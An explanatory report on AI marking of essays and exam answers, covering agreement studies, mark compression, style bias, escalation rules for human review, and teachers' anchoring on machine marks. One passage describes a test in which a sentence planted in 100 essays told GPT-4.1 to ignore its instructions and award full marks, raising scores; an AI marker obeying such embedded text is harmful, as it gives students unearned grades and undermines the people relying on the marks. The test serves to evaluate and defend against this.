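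### The OpRaise study of university essays

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from May 2026, compares AI marks with the marks that psychology students at three UK universities had received for their degrees. The 125 students volunteered 761 essays from 2022 to 2025, covering 50 modules. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They tried 27 prompts on each model with a fifth of the essays and kept the most accurate prompt for each. They also combined the three models' marks into a weighted average, which gave these results:

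| University | Essays | Same degree class as human mark | Average gap (out of 100) | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) comes from the same project and analyses the same 761 essays, so it does not independently confirm the first study. It does add useful checks. In one, the researchers left out the essays they had used to choose the prompts and got nearly the same agreement.

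The Cambridge figures are within the range that human markers achieve. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research on psychology degrees and university exams in which two markers' scores correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93. The best single model reached 0.67 at Cambridge, but only 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan. Each essay the models marked had only one official mark, so nobody knows how closely two people would have agreed on it.

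It is also unclear why the universities differed. Student Voice AI's *Cambridge AI marking study finds gaps in agreement with human grades* (2026) points out that the Cambridge essays came from invigilated exams, the Manchester Metropolitan essays from coursework, and the Nottingham essays from both. But Corsi and colleagues found that, within each university, the type of assessment did not predict the size of the errors. The mix of strong and weak essays explained only about an eighth of the gap between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. The rest could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking.

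GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge but the lowest at the other two universities. Including the full marking rubric in the prompt did not improve any model's accuracy, and it made Gemini's marks worse by about 1.3 points on average. The best prompts for Claude and Gemini contained no rubric. This is a problem for anyone who has to explain a mark, because students can reasonably expect marks to follow from the published criteria.

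### Compression towards the middle

All three models gave too many middling marks. Compression means that the marks lie closer together than they should, so that weak work gets too much and strong work too little. Suppose, as an invented example, that a machine marks according to this rule:

machine mark = 62 + 0.6 × (human mark − 62)

This machine gives 69.8 to an essay that deserves 75, so the essay misses a First, the top class of a UK degree, which starts at 70. An essay that deserves 36 gets 46.4 and passes, since the pass mark is 40. The machine still ranks every student correctly, and in a class with an average of 62 its average is also correct, so an examiner who checked only the correlation and the average would find nothing wrong.

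In the OpRaise data, each model's marks had 46% to 83% of the spread of the human marks, depending on the model and university. Corsi and colleagues found that the combined mark was on average 11.6 points too high for essays that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 points too low for Firsts. Essays with human marks from 60 to 64 had an average error of only −1.7 points.

Some of this would happen with a second human marker too. Human marks contain errors, and an essay with a very high mark is more likely than others to have had a generous marker, so the next marker will tend to give it less. The line that best predicts one set of marks from another has

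slope = correlation × (spread of second set / spread of first set)

If two people's marks have equal spread and correlate at 0.6, regressing one set on the other gives a slope of 0.6, even though neither person compresses the scale. The models' slopes were only 0.25 to 0.30, and their marks had a narrower spread, so human error doesn't fully explain the low slopes. But the errors of nearly 12 points probably overstate how far the models' marks were from what those essays deserved.

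In the invented example, an examiner could undo the compression by stretching the marks back out, but real marks also contain random errors, which stretching enlarges. When Corsi and colleagues stretched the combined marks to match the human spread, the average error was about 1.15 points higher than when they added a fixed correction. Telling the models not to bunch their marks did not help either.

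Using several models does not solve the problem, because they make similar mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the essays, whereas Corsi and colleagues would expect 19% if the errors were independent. The models agreed with each other most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with people. Agreement between two models is therefore much weaker evidence that a mark is right than agreement between two people who marked separately.

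### Length, vocabulary and writing style

OpRaise also reported that the models were oversensitive to language, giving higher marks to longer essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. The later paper found that length and vocabulary also predicted the human marks, but sentence complexity predicted only the machine marks. Measured features of the text, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined machine marks and 11.1% of the variation in the human ones. Some of that difference comes from averaging the models' marks, but the same factors still explained at least 32% of the variation in each model's own marks.

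Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of style more directly. They wrote answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then made three versions of each: one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked all the answers out of 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, style or informal language.

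| Change to the essay | Marks lost, Llama 3.3 | Marks lost, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant penalty. For essays, the instruction to ignore style did not work. But the study used only 20 essay questions, and no human markers scored the altered versions. Turning an argument into slang may make it less precise, so some of the penalty may be deserved.

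Larger datasets show a similar weakness in older open models. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) found that models often marked grammar and conventions more harshly than people did. The best model in the study, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a QWK of 0.60 when it gave one overall mark to essays by American school students, but only 0.32 when it gave six separate marks to essays by English learners. The two sets of students differed, so the number of separate marks may not explain the whole drop.

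### What students and staff said

OpRaise also held nine focus groups with 14 members of staff and 11 students. Some students said they would feel cheated if AI marked their work. Participants were more tolerant of differences between human markers, which some welcomed, than of differences between a person and a machine. They found it hard to tell AI comments from human ones of the same length. Without a length limit, the AI wrote three to eight times as much as a human marker, which some participants liked and others thought would put them off.

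Staff suspected that universities would use AI to cut jobs. Some participants thought people might trust "a specialised marking tool" more than "AI marking". That would be a poor reason for trust, since a new name does not change the marks. Staff, students and the project's advisory board agreed that AI should never decide the final mark, though the board thought it could help find errors and scripts that need another look. Twenty-five people are too few to show how common these views are.

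### Estonia's school-leaving essays

Karjus and colleagues found a more favourable result in Estonia, at least for younger students. They used 781 essays from year 9 and 764 from year 12, each marked by two people. They compared the models' totals, out of 27, with the average of the two people's totals. They also counted how often the models' totals fell within a "human range", which ran from the sum of the lower marks on each criterion to the sum of the higher marks.

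| Model | Year | Average bias | Average gap | In human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 9 | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 12 | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |

Even the best model scored outside the human range about a third of the time, according to figures from Karjus and colleagues, although they conclude that scores always stayed within that range and that the models were about as accurate as human raters. The range is also generous, because it can be wider than the gap between the two people's totals. On some criteria, such as vocabulary, the models disagreed with the human raters only slightly more than the raters disagreed with each other. But GPT-4.1 gave year 12 students almost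 five points too many, and a harsher prompt reduced this by less than half a point.

Whether a machine marks higher or lower than people depends on the model and the exam. In the OpRaise study, all three models marked lower than people on average. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on another study that found the opposite. An examiner therefore cannot safely apply a correction from someone else's study.

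The Estonian team also tested whether students could cheat. They added a sentence to 100 year 9 essays telling the model to ignore its instructions and award full marks. GPT-4.1's totals rose by 6.43 points on average, and every essay gained at least two. A person who read the essay would probably notice the sentence, but one who read only the suggested mark and its explanation might not.

In another test, GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for the year 12 exam, then marked them in separate runs and gave 19 of them full marks. Of the 764 student essays, one human marker had given full marks to seven and the other to two. No person marked the 20 machine-written essays, so the test cannot show whether they deserved their marks or whether the model favours writing like its own.

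### Earlier scripts in the same session

A chatbot processes the earlier part of a conversation each time it replies, so if a teacher pastes in one essay after another, the previous essays and their marks become part of the input for the next one. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on 50 of the 180 reading reports from a graduate software engineering course. Grok-4.1-Fast marked the reports three times in each of three ways: separately, in one continuing session in alphabetical order of file name, and in one continuing session in reverse order.

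Marks from both continuing sessions differed significantly from the independent marks. The order of the reports did not significantly change the overall level of the marks, but individual students' marks varied between the two orders. Consistency between the orders was 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect, whereas repeated independent runs on the full set of reports reached at least 0.67. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs, but the lower consistency suggests that a student's mark can depend on whose work came before.

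It is less certain that independent marking is more accurate. Independent marking put 42% of the reports with low human grades in its bottom fifth, compared with 33% and 25% for the two continuing sessions. These percentages imply only about a dozen low-graded reports, so the difference is just one or two reports. Starting a new session for every script is still a sensible precaution, as it takes little extra effort and prevents earlier scripts from influencing the mark.

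### Newer models and local training

Some of these findings may not hold for newer models. Jadhav and colleagues tested older open models, and current ones may follow an instruction to ignore style more reliably. Newer models have also replaced those used in the Estonian study. Compression may be harder to remove, since it appeared in 2026 models from three companies and persisted when the researchers changed the prompt. However, they tested Google's smaller Flash model rather than a larger Gemini, and gave none of the models marked essays as examples.

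A newer model is not always a better marker. In the study by Habibullah and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 was less accurate than a human marker on the computer vision exam, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate. Training a model on local marks may help more. The researchers trained five small open models on about 3,900 marked answers from the two exams. Each model then did at least as well as a human marker on both exams, and the harsh prompts had almost no effect. The OpRaise study did not test this kind of training on essays, where the human marks are less consistent.

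### Testing a machine on one's own scripts

OpRaise recommends that each university test AI marking on its own assessments before using it. The following procedure would do this for one exam or assignment.

1. Collect at least 200 past scripts for the same kind of task. Include extra scripts from the top and bottom of the scale and near important grade boundaries, where compression does the most damage.
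2. Have two people mark every script independently, without seeing each other's marks or the machine's. Without two human marks, there is no way to tell how much disagreement is normal.
3. Set the limits before running the machine. For example, its average gap from each person must be no larger than the gap between the two people, overall and in each grade band.
4. Use half the scripts to choose the model and prompt, and keep the other half for the final test. With 100 test scripts, an agreement rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Kucia and colleagues found that bias on grammar often showed up in very small samples, but that bias on content and organisation usually took much larger ones.
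5. Record the exact model version, prompt and settings, and mark each script in a new session. Run some scripts several times to see whether the marks change.
6. Compare the spread of the machine's marks with the spread of each person's marks, and count how many students would cross a grade boundary. Look at the average error separately for weak, middling and strong scripts.
7. Make altered copies of some scripts. Change the style but keep the content, pad the text, add an instruction to the model, and include correct answers that use an unusual method. Have people mark these copies too, so that any change the machine makes has a human comparison.
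8. Use the machine only for the questions on which it stayed within the limits, and leave the others to people. Repeat the test when the model, the prompt or the type of question changes.

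## Choosing which marks a person checks

A machine that does well in a test on an institution's own scripts will still give some wrong marks in the real exam, so the institution has to choose which marks a person checks before release. Checking every mark would lose much of the saving in labour, but reviewers who check only a selection can catch only the wrong marks in that selection.

### Errors left after review

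The number of wrong marks that remain after a supervision gate is roughly

errors left = N × e × (1 − r × d)

N is the number of scripts, e is the machine's error rate, r is the share of errors that reach a person, and d is the chance that the person corrects such an error. In practice d is below 1, because reviewers let some wrong marks stand. The institution also has to define an error, for example as a mark more than five points from the one a panel of examiners would agree on.

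In an invented example, a machine marks 1,000 scripts and gets 100 wrong (e = 0.10), and reviewers correct 60% of the wrong marks they check (d = 0.6). Checking a random 20% of scripts covers 20% of the wrong marks (r = 0.2) and leaves 1,000 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.6) = 88 errors. An escalation rule that sends half of the wrong marks to reviewers leaves 70, and reviewing every script leaves 40. If the escalation rule also sends 20% of scripts to reviewers, they read as many scripts as in the random check but correct 30 errors instead of 12.

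Reviewers can also spoil marks that were right. If they read a share s of the correct marks and wrongly change a share f of those, they add

errors added = N × (1 − e) × s × f

The table shows the total number of wrong marks for three invented values of f.

| Gate | Scripts read | f = 0 | f = 0.02 | f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Random 20% | 200 | 88 | 92 | 97 |
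| Escalation of 20% | 200 | 70 | 73 | 78 |
| Review of everything | 1,000 | 40 | 58 | 85 |

When reviewers spoil more than 4% of the correct marks they read, reviewing every mark leaves more errors than escalation and costs five times as much. Above about 6.7%, it leaves more errors than no review. An institution that plans to review every mark needs to know f as well as d. The count also gives the same weight to an error of one mark as to an error of ten, so an institution that cares most about large errors should calculate the formula for those separately.

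### What each gate catches, misses and costs

| Gate | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every mark | Any error the reviewer recognises | Errors the reviewer accepts | One reading of every script |
| Double marking | Errors that put the machine far from the person | Errors both make, and gaps too small for a third reading | A full human marking of every script, plus third readings |
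| Random sampling | An equal share of every kind of error | Whatever falls outside the sample | Fixed in advance |
| Escalation by confidence | Close calls between two marks | Wrong marks with a high confidence value | Depends on the threshold; also needs many human-marked scripts |
| Escalation by disagreement | Answers on which at least one model is plainly wrong | Errors that all the models make | Running several models, plus the readings |
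| Escalation near a grade boundary | Small errors that would change a grade | Large errors that carry a script well past the boundary | Depends on how many scripts lie near a boundary |

Double marking protects a student even when nobody notices an error, because the person's mark counts towards the result. But the rule for combining the marks can still produce a wrong grade. Suppose an essay deserves 62, and the person gives it 62 but the machine gives it 54. If a third reader marks the essay only when the gap exceeds ten marks, this gap of eight is too small, and the average of 58 puts the essay below a grade boundary at 60.

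Third readings add little work if the two markers usually agree. In Estonia's upper secondary exam, where both markers are people, 5.5% of 7,220 essays needed a third reader in 2023 and ten needed a fourth, according to Karjus and colleagues. That is about 2.06 readings per essay. Replacing one marker with a machine would reduce human readings to about 1.06 per essay, provided the machine differed from people no more often than people differ from each other. More essays would need a third reader if the machine marked several points too high, as GPT-4.1 did on the year 12 trial essays.

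The machine can also mark scripts after a person has marked them. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) found that GPT models' marks correlated strongly with a human grader's, especially when the models had template answers. Discrepancies remained, and the study recommends using the models as a "second grader" whose disagreements prompt another look. A person still marks every script, so this does not reduce the initial marking work, but it may improve the human marking. Because the person marks first, the machine's mark cannot influence that initial mark.

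Random sampling is the best way to estimate how often the machine is wrong, though it is a poor way to find individual errors. If a random sample of 200 scripts contains 20 wrong marks and reviewers find them all, the machine's error rate is probably between 6% and 14%. If reviewers miss some, the estimate will be too low. With d = 0.6, they would find only 12 of the 20, and the institution would estimate the error rate at 6% instead of 10%. Having reviewers mark the sampled scripts without seeing the machine's marks removes one cause of missed errors.

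### Escalation by confidence in Texas

The Texas Education Agency's rule of December 2023 requires human scorers to mark at least a quarter of the written answers on the English-language tests and every answer on the Spanish-language tests. In spring 2024 the human share was 28.2%, according to the agency's technical report. Texas Public Radio reported in September 2026 that people still reviewed at least a quarter.

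| Route to a human scorer, spring 2024 | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Unusual vocabulary or scores | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| Total | 27.8% | 29.2% |

About a sixth of the answers went through the low-confidence route, rather than a tenth, because the original engine and the version retrained during the scoring period each flag the tenth of answers they are least confident about.

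The contractors produce the confidence value with a statistical model fitted to answers that people have already marked. The model uses the engine's outputs to predict whether the engine's score will match the human one. For each answer, the engine calculates a probability for every possible score. If it gives a 1 a probability of 0.51 and a 2 a probability of 0.47 (invented figures), the score could easily have been a 2. The agency notes that low-confidence answers often lie on the border between two score points.

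The answers the engine scored with low confidence were harder to mark. On short answers, the engine's score matched the human score 87.1% of the time in the random sample and 72.5% in the low-confidence group. Human scorers also agreed with each other less often in that group (78.9% compared with 84.8%), so some of these answers are hard for people to mark too. On essays, the average match for the ideas score, which runs from 0 to 6, fell from about 54% to 38%.

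These figures allow a rough estimate of r for the short answers. A human scorer would disagree with the engine on about 12.9% of them. The low-confidence group held 16.3% of the answers, and scorers disagreed with the engine on 27.5% of those, so its share of all the disagreements was

0.163 × 0.275 / 0.129 ≈ 35%

The random draw adds about another 10%. Human scorers therefore read about 45% of the answers on which they would have disagreed with the engine, while a random check of the same size would have covered 28% of them. Among the short answers that no person read, about one in ten would have received a different score from a human scorer. Many of these differences are not engine errors, since two human scorers also give different scores about 15% of the time. For the same reason, human scorers will sometimes replace a correct engine score with a wrong one.

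On every question, human scorers gave zero to at least 97% of the answers flagged for unusual vocabulary, about 65,000 answers in all, and the technical report suggests that the state could stop sending these to people. Essays flagged for unusual scores, however, received human marks across almost the whole scale, so human review was more useful for them.

Some answers never reach a person before scores are released. The engine gives zero to very short essays and to those that copy at least 80% of their text from the passage or the question. Together with blank answers, refusals and answers in Spanish, these made up about 10% of essays in spring 2024 and about 16% of those in third grade. Most of the zeros are probably right. But if a child copied long quotations and then added a good point of her own, a person would read the essay only if someone challenged the score.

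Officials estimated that having people score everything would have cost an extra $15–20 million a year, according to the News-Journal. An agency representative told The Austin Chronicle that the state saved about $9.8 million by hiring almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024 than the year before, when it hired roughly 15,000. The Chronicle's scorer counts are much higher than The Texas Tribune's, but in both the number fell by about two-thirds.

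### Escalation by disagreement in physics

An institution without thousands of human-marked answers can run several models on the same script and send it to a person when they disagree. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested this on four sets of work:

- 1,151 structured questions from textbooks, from A-levels and from GCSEs, which pupils in England take at about 16. Most were worth one or two marks. Three people marked each answer, and the majority decided.
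- 771 questions from Durham University exams, mostly worth three to six marks. The person who set each question marked the answer.
- 55 scripts of five short essays each, on topics such as the Kuhn–Popper debate about how science progresses. Five people marked each script out of 100, and the researchers took the average.
- 1,400 plots from 100 submissions to a laboratory course. Three people scored each plot from 0 to 5.

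Five models marked the work: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. The last two could not process images, so only the other three marked the plots. The researchers averaged the models' marks to get a committee mark, and defined its error as its distance from the human mark. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' marks divided by the marks available. If five models give 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0 on a two-mark question, the disagreement is about 0.4.

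They then ranked the answers by disagreement and calculated how much of the committee's total error a person would see by starting at the top of the list.

| Work | Rank correlation of machine and human marks | Rank correlation of disagreement and error |
|---|---|---|
| Structured questions | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| University exam questions | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Plots | 0.84 to 0.91 (single models) | 0.13 |
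| Essays | 0.09 | −0.28 |

Escalation worked very well for the structured questions. The 20% of answers on which the models disagreed most contained 59% of the total error, and the top 5% contained 19%. Excluding that 20% reduced the average error from 12.7% of the available marks to 6.5%. Most of these questions have one right answer, so when two models give different marks, at least one must be wrong.

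For the plots, escalation did no better than random sampling, although the models ranked the plots much as people did. Most errors were small differences over which point on the scale a plot deserved, and errors were no more common where the models disagreed. So even when machines mark a task well, there may be no useful sign of which marks are wrong.

Escalation did slightly worse than random sampling on the essays. This result is hard to interpret because the human markers barely agreed with each other, with an average correlation of 0.05 between two markers' rankings. Error was measured as distance from the markers' average, which therefore reflected little agreement. With only 55 scripts, the true correlation between the models' disagreement and error could also be close to zero. Disagreement between models might still help predict error on an essay exam with consistent human marking,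 but this study gives no reason to rely on it. Yeadon and colleagues recommend full human marking or later moderation for holistic tasks.

The researchers also gave the models five marked example scripts. The committee's average error on the essays fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2, less than the average difference of 6.8 marks between two human markers. But its ranking of the scripts still had almost no relation to the human ranking. The models' marks had moved close to the human average without the models getting better at telling strong essays from weak ones. An institution that looked only at the average error might conclude that the essays needed very little checking.

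The 59% for structured questions is probably higher than it would be in a real exam. The answers came from GPT-3.5, because the researchers had no student answers to these questions. They also assumed that the person would mark every escalated answer correctly. With d = 0.6, the check would remove about 35% of the error, compared with 12% for a random check of the same size.

Part of the strong correlation also arises because the committee mark is an average. Suppose four models give 1 on a one-mark question and the fifth gives 0. The committee mark is 0.8, so if the human mark is 1, the answer counts as having both disagreement and an error of 0.2. An exam board that rounds to whole marks would still award the correct 1, so escalating the answer would gain nothing.

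Supplying the official solutions is a first step that needs no human reading. It reduced the committee's average error on structured questions from 12.7% to 8.3% of the available marks. The escalation figures come from models that did not have the solutions, so they do not show how much escalation would add after this step.

### Escalation near a grade boundary

A wrong mark changes a student's grade only if the error moves it across a grade boundary, so a reviewer's time is better spent on marks near a boundary. If the machine's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five marks, and the pass mark is 40, there is roughly a one in three chance that a script given 42 should have failed. For a script given 50, the chance is about 2%.

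The amount of checking rises quickly with the number of boundaries. If boundaries come every ten marks, checking two marks on each side of every boundary means checking four of every ten possible marks. Checking only around the boundaries with the largest consequences, such as the pass mark, takes less work.

Compression moves the scripts that need checking away from the official boundary. If a machine pulls every mark two-fifths of the way towards 62, an essay worth exactly 40 gets 48.8, and a reviewer who checks only machine marks from 37 to 43 will miss it. Scripts on the border between passing and failing get machine marks of around 49, and those on the border of a First get around 67. An institution can find these points in its own trial data by looking up the machine marks of scripts that people marked near each boundary.

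### Confident errors and unusual work

A confident error is a wrong mark that comes with no sign of doubt, so no escalation rule selects it. Yeadon and colleagues found 22 structured answers where all five models gave full marks and the human mark was zero, or the reverse. The models had no solutions to work from. Because the models agreed completely on these answers, they ranked last for human attention. The 22 answers made up about 15% of the committee's total error, by calculation from the published figures.

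In 13 of the 22 cases, the models gave full marks to a wrong answer that looked right. All were on one-mark numerical questions. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool, and the answer had sensible units but left out air pressure.

In the other nine cases, the models gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks. Some of these answers were estimates within a reasonable range, some differed from the expected number only by rounding, and some explained the physics correctly in different words. When the models had the official solutions, they unanimously gave full marks to 2 wrong answers, down from 13, but unanimously gave zero to 12 correct answers, up from 9. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the solution may have acted as a stricter template.

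A mistake in the mark scheme could produce many such errors at once. When the researchers supplied deliberately false solutions, the committee's average error rose to 31.6% of the available marks, and on five longer questions every model gave zero to a fully correct answer. If every model compares the script with the same faulty solution, their agreement is not evidence that the mark is right. A person who works through the solutions before marking begins can prevent this with less work than any later check would take.

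A confidence value has a related weakness, because the confidence model is fitted to answers that scorers have already marked, and few of those are unusual. They therefore provide little evidence about when the engine fails on unusual work. An original argument in ordinary vocabulary may also produce the same pattern of outputs as a routine middling essay, and so receive an equally high confidence value.

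An average value of r can hide this. Suppose, in the invented exam of 1,000 scripts, that 20 scripts are unusual and the machine gets half of them wrong. The escalation rule catches 50 of the 100 errors overall, but only one of the ten on unusual work. With d = 0.6, the errors left are:

- unusual scripts: 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 9.4 errors in 20 scripts, or 47%
- other scripts: 90 − 0.6 × 49 = 60.6 errors in 980 scripts, or about 6%

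The total is still 70, so the rule would seem to the institution to work well on average, even though nearly half of the students with unusual work had the wrong mark. A random 20% check would include two of the ten errors on average, compared with one under the escalation rule, but only a person who reads every script can be expected to see them all. A task that invites original answers therefore needs a human marker from the start or independent double marking.

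### Releasing most marks unread

The four American political science courses that Libnanews describes relied much less on checking marks before release. GPT-4 marked about 2,700 of the 3,080 short answers, after teachers had prepared the criteria and marked examples. Any of the 271 students could then ask for a person to re-mark an answer, the only human check on GPT-4's marks that Libnanews mentions.

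Under such an arrangement, r depends on the students. Each had about 11 answers in the study, so if the model got 10% of its marks wrong (an invented rate), the average student would have about one wrong mark. A person would check it only if the student noticed it and thought it worth a request. A student whose mark was too high would have no reason to ask, so challenges would mostly correct marks that were too low.

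The students found human comments slightly more useful than the model's. The researchers did not establish how much time teachers generally save, or show a lasting effect on learning. Teachers who use this arrangement could keep some of the answers they have marked out of the prompt, then compare the model's marks for those answers with their own before releasing anything.

### Dividing the readings between gates

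An institution with capacity for 200 human readings can divide them between the most doubtful scripts and a random sample of the rest. Suppose that in the same invented exam reviewers read the 150 most doubtful scripts, which contain 42 errors, and 50 drawn at random from the other 850. The random sample will contain three or four errors on average. Reviewers would correct about 27 errors in total, compared with 30 if they read the 200 most doubtful scripts instead.

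By giving up those three corrections, the institution learns how often the escalation rule lets a wrong mark through. Fifty random scripts from one exam are too few to measure this, but ten similar exams would give 500, enough to estimate an error rate of about 7% to within roughly two percentage points, if the reviewers recognise the errors they see. The random scripts should come from those the rule let through, because reviewers will read the doubtful ones anyway.

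How much to spend on escalation depends on whether the signal works for the task. Disagreement between models is a good choice for questions with one right answer. For essays, the evidence from Texas is more encouraging than that from physics. But the Texas engine was trained on thousands of human-marked answers to each question, and its confidence value is based on direct comparison with human scores. A university department that prompts a few chatbots has neither. Unless it has shown on its own past scripts that disagreement points to wrong marks, it should have people mark the essays and use the models, if at all, as second markers.

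## Whether reviewers correct a wrong machine mark

Sending a wrong mark to a reviewer helps the student only if the reviewer changes it. Experiments suggest that the chance of this, d, varies widely.

Two tendencies can make reviewers less likely to correct a wrong machine mark. Anchoring is the tendency to give a number close to one already seen. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. A colleague's mark can also anchor a reviewer, so researchers have to compare the effects of machine marks and colleagues' marks to find out what the machine adds.

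### The pull of a number already seen

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, recounts a well-known demonstration from 1974. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of numbers that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. A simple way to describe the pull is

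final answer = own answer + w × (number shown − own answer)

A person who ignores the number has a w of 0, and one who copies it has a w of 1. If both groups would have given the same answer without the wheel, then w = (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36.

Scores from a machine can have a similar effect. Rhue (2019), in *Beauty is in the AI of the Beholder*, asked online workers to rate the attractiveness of 26 Miss America contestants from photographs. Workers who saw no score gave an average of 70.5 out of 100. Those who saw a score from Face++, a commercial face-analysis program, gave an average of 73.9. The program's own average was 80.1, so the workers who saw its scores were a little over a third of the way towards it.

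Workers also guessed the contestants' ages, and Rhue found no significant effect of showing them the software's estimates. Rhue concluded that the software's scores anchor subjective judgements but not objective ones. This is less certain given other figures in the paper: workers' guesses differed from the software's estimates by 6.3 years on average when workers had not seen the estimates, and by 3.9 years when they had. An essay mark is probably more like a rating of attractiveness than a guess at an age, since nobody can look up the right mark.

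The software tended to give lower attractiveness scores to contestants with darker skin, though the evidence for this was weak. Rhue detected no such bias in workers who had not seen the scores, but workers who had seen them gave lower ratings to contestants with darker skin. The result is tentative because the study used only 26 photographs, but it raises the possibility that a reviewer will pass on a machine's bias that they would not have shown alone.

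### Greek teachers and a suggested mark of 5

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the most direct test with teachers, a preregistered online survey experiment with 1,339 working teachers across Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with a list showing which of its five answers were right and, below it, a suggested mark of 5 out of 10.

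The suggested mark was always 5, which was always wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, so the 5 was too harsh. Others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also randomised whether the survey attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system. Teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark, in either direction.

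| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, algorithm's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

These figures come from the paper's tables. The news site Silicon Canals noticed that the main text gives slightly different figures, such as 1.386 instead of 1.384, but the pattern is the same.

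When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they believed an algorithm, rather than a colleague, had given it. Those who believed a colleague had given it ended up 1.384 away on average. After adjustment for the teachers' subject, county, experience and other characteristics, the gap was 0.300 larger with an algorithm, which is the 22% increase that the researchers report. Without the adjustment, it was 0.200 larger, or about 14%. The confidence interval for the adjusted increase runs from about 8% to 36%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

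For lenient marks, the researchers found no significant difference between the two labels, but the label may still have had an effect. The interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, in either direction.

### How much of the gap came from the label

A teacher who left the harsh mark of 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3 points. Teachers who thought a colleague had set the mark had an average gap of 1.384 points, 46% of the full 3. The algorithm label added another 0.300 points, or 10%, so most of the gap would have been there without any mention of a machine.

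The experiment had no group that marked the exercise without a suggested mark, so anchoring may not account for the whole 1.384. Some teachers may have thought that the five answers did not deserve equal credit, or may have been strict markers. The same researchers have registered a further survey, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, which includes a control group with no AI input. Comparison with that group would directly measure the effect of a suggested mark.

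The gaps also hint at a second tendency. Under the colleague label, teachers were further from the fair mark when the 5 was lenient (1.930) than when it was harsh (1.384). Silicon Canals points out that a general inclination to mark upwards would produce this pattern, because it brings a teacher closer to 8 but takes them further from 2. Suppose that the 5 pulls teachers' marks by an amount A in both versions, and that generosity raises them by G. If hardly anyone marked above 8 in the harsh version or below 2 in the lenient one, then

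gap when harsh = A − G

gap when lenient = A + G

On these assumptions, the 5 pulled teachers' marks about equally whether they thought it came from a colleague (A = 1.66) or an algorithm (A = 1.70). Teachers were less generous when they thought it came from the algorithm (G = 0.11, against 0.27 for the colleague). With the algorithm label, they gave about 6.4 instead of 6.6 in the harsh version and 3.8 instead of 3.9 in the lenient one.

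The difference in the lenient version could easily be due to chance, so this reading is no better supported than the researchers' own, that teachers defer to strict machines. A student whose work deserved 8 loses out under both readings. But to fix the problem, a school would need to know whether its teachers trust the machine too much or have stopped giving students the benefit of the doubt.

### Why teachers might accept a strict machine

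Megalokonomou offers an explanation in Monash University's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The researchers looked for evidence of this by asking teachers to rate whoever had set the mark on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood its reasoning. They then used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that passes through some intermediate variable and a part that does not:

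total effect = (effect of label on rating × association of rating with gap) + direct effect

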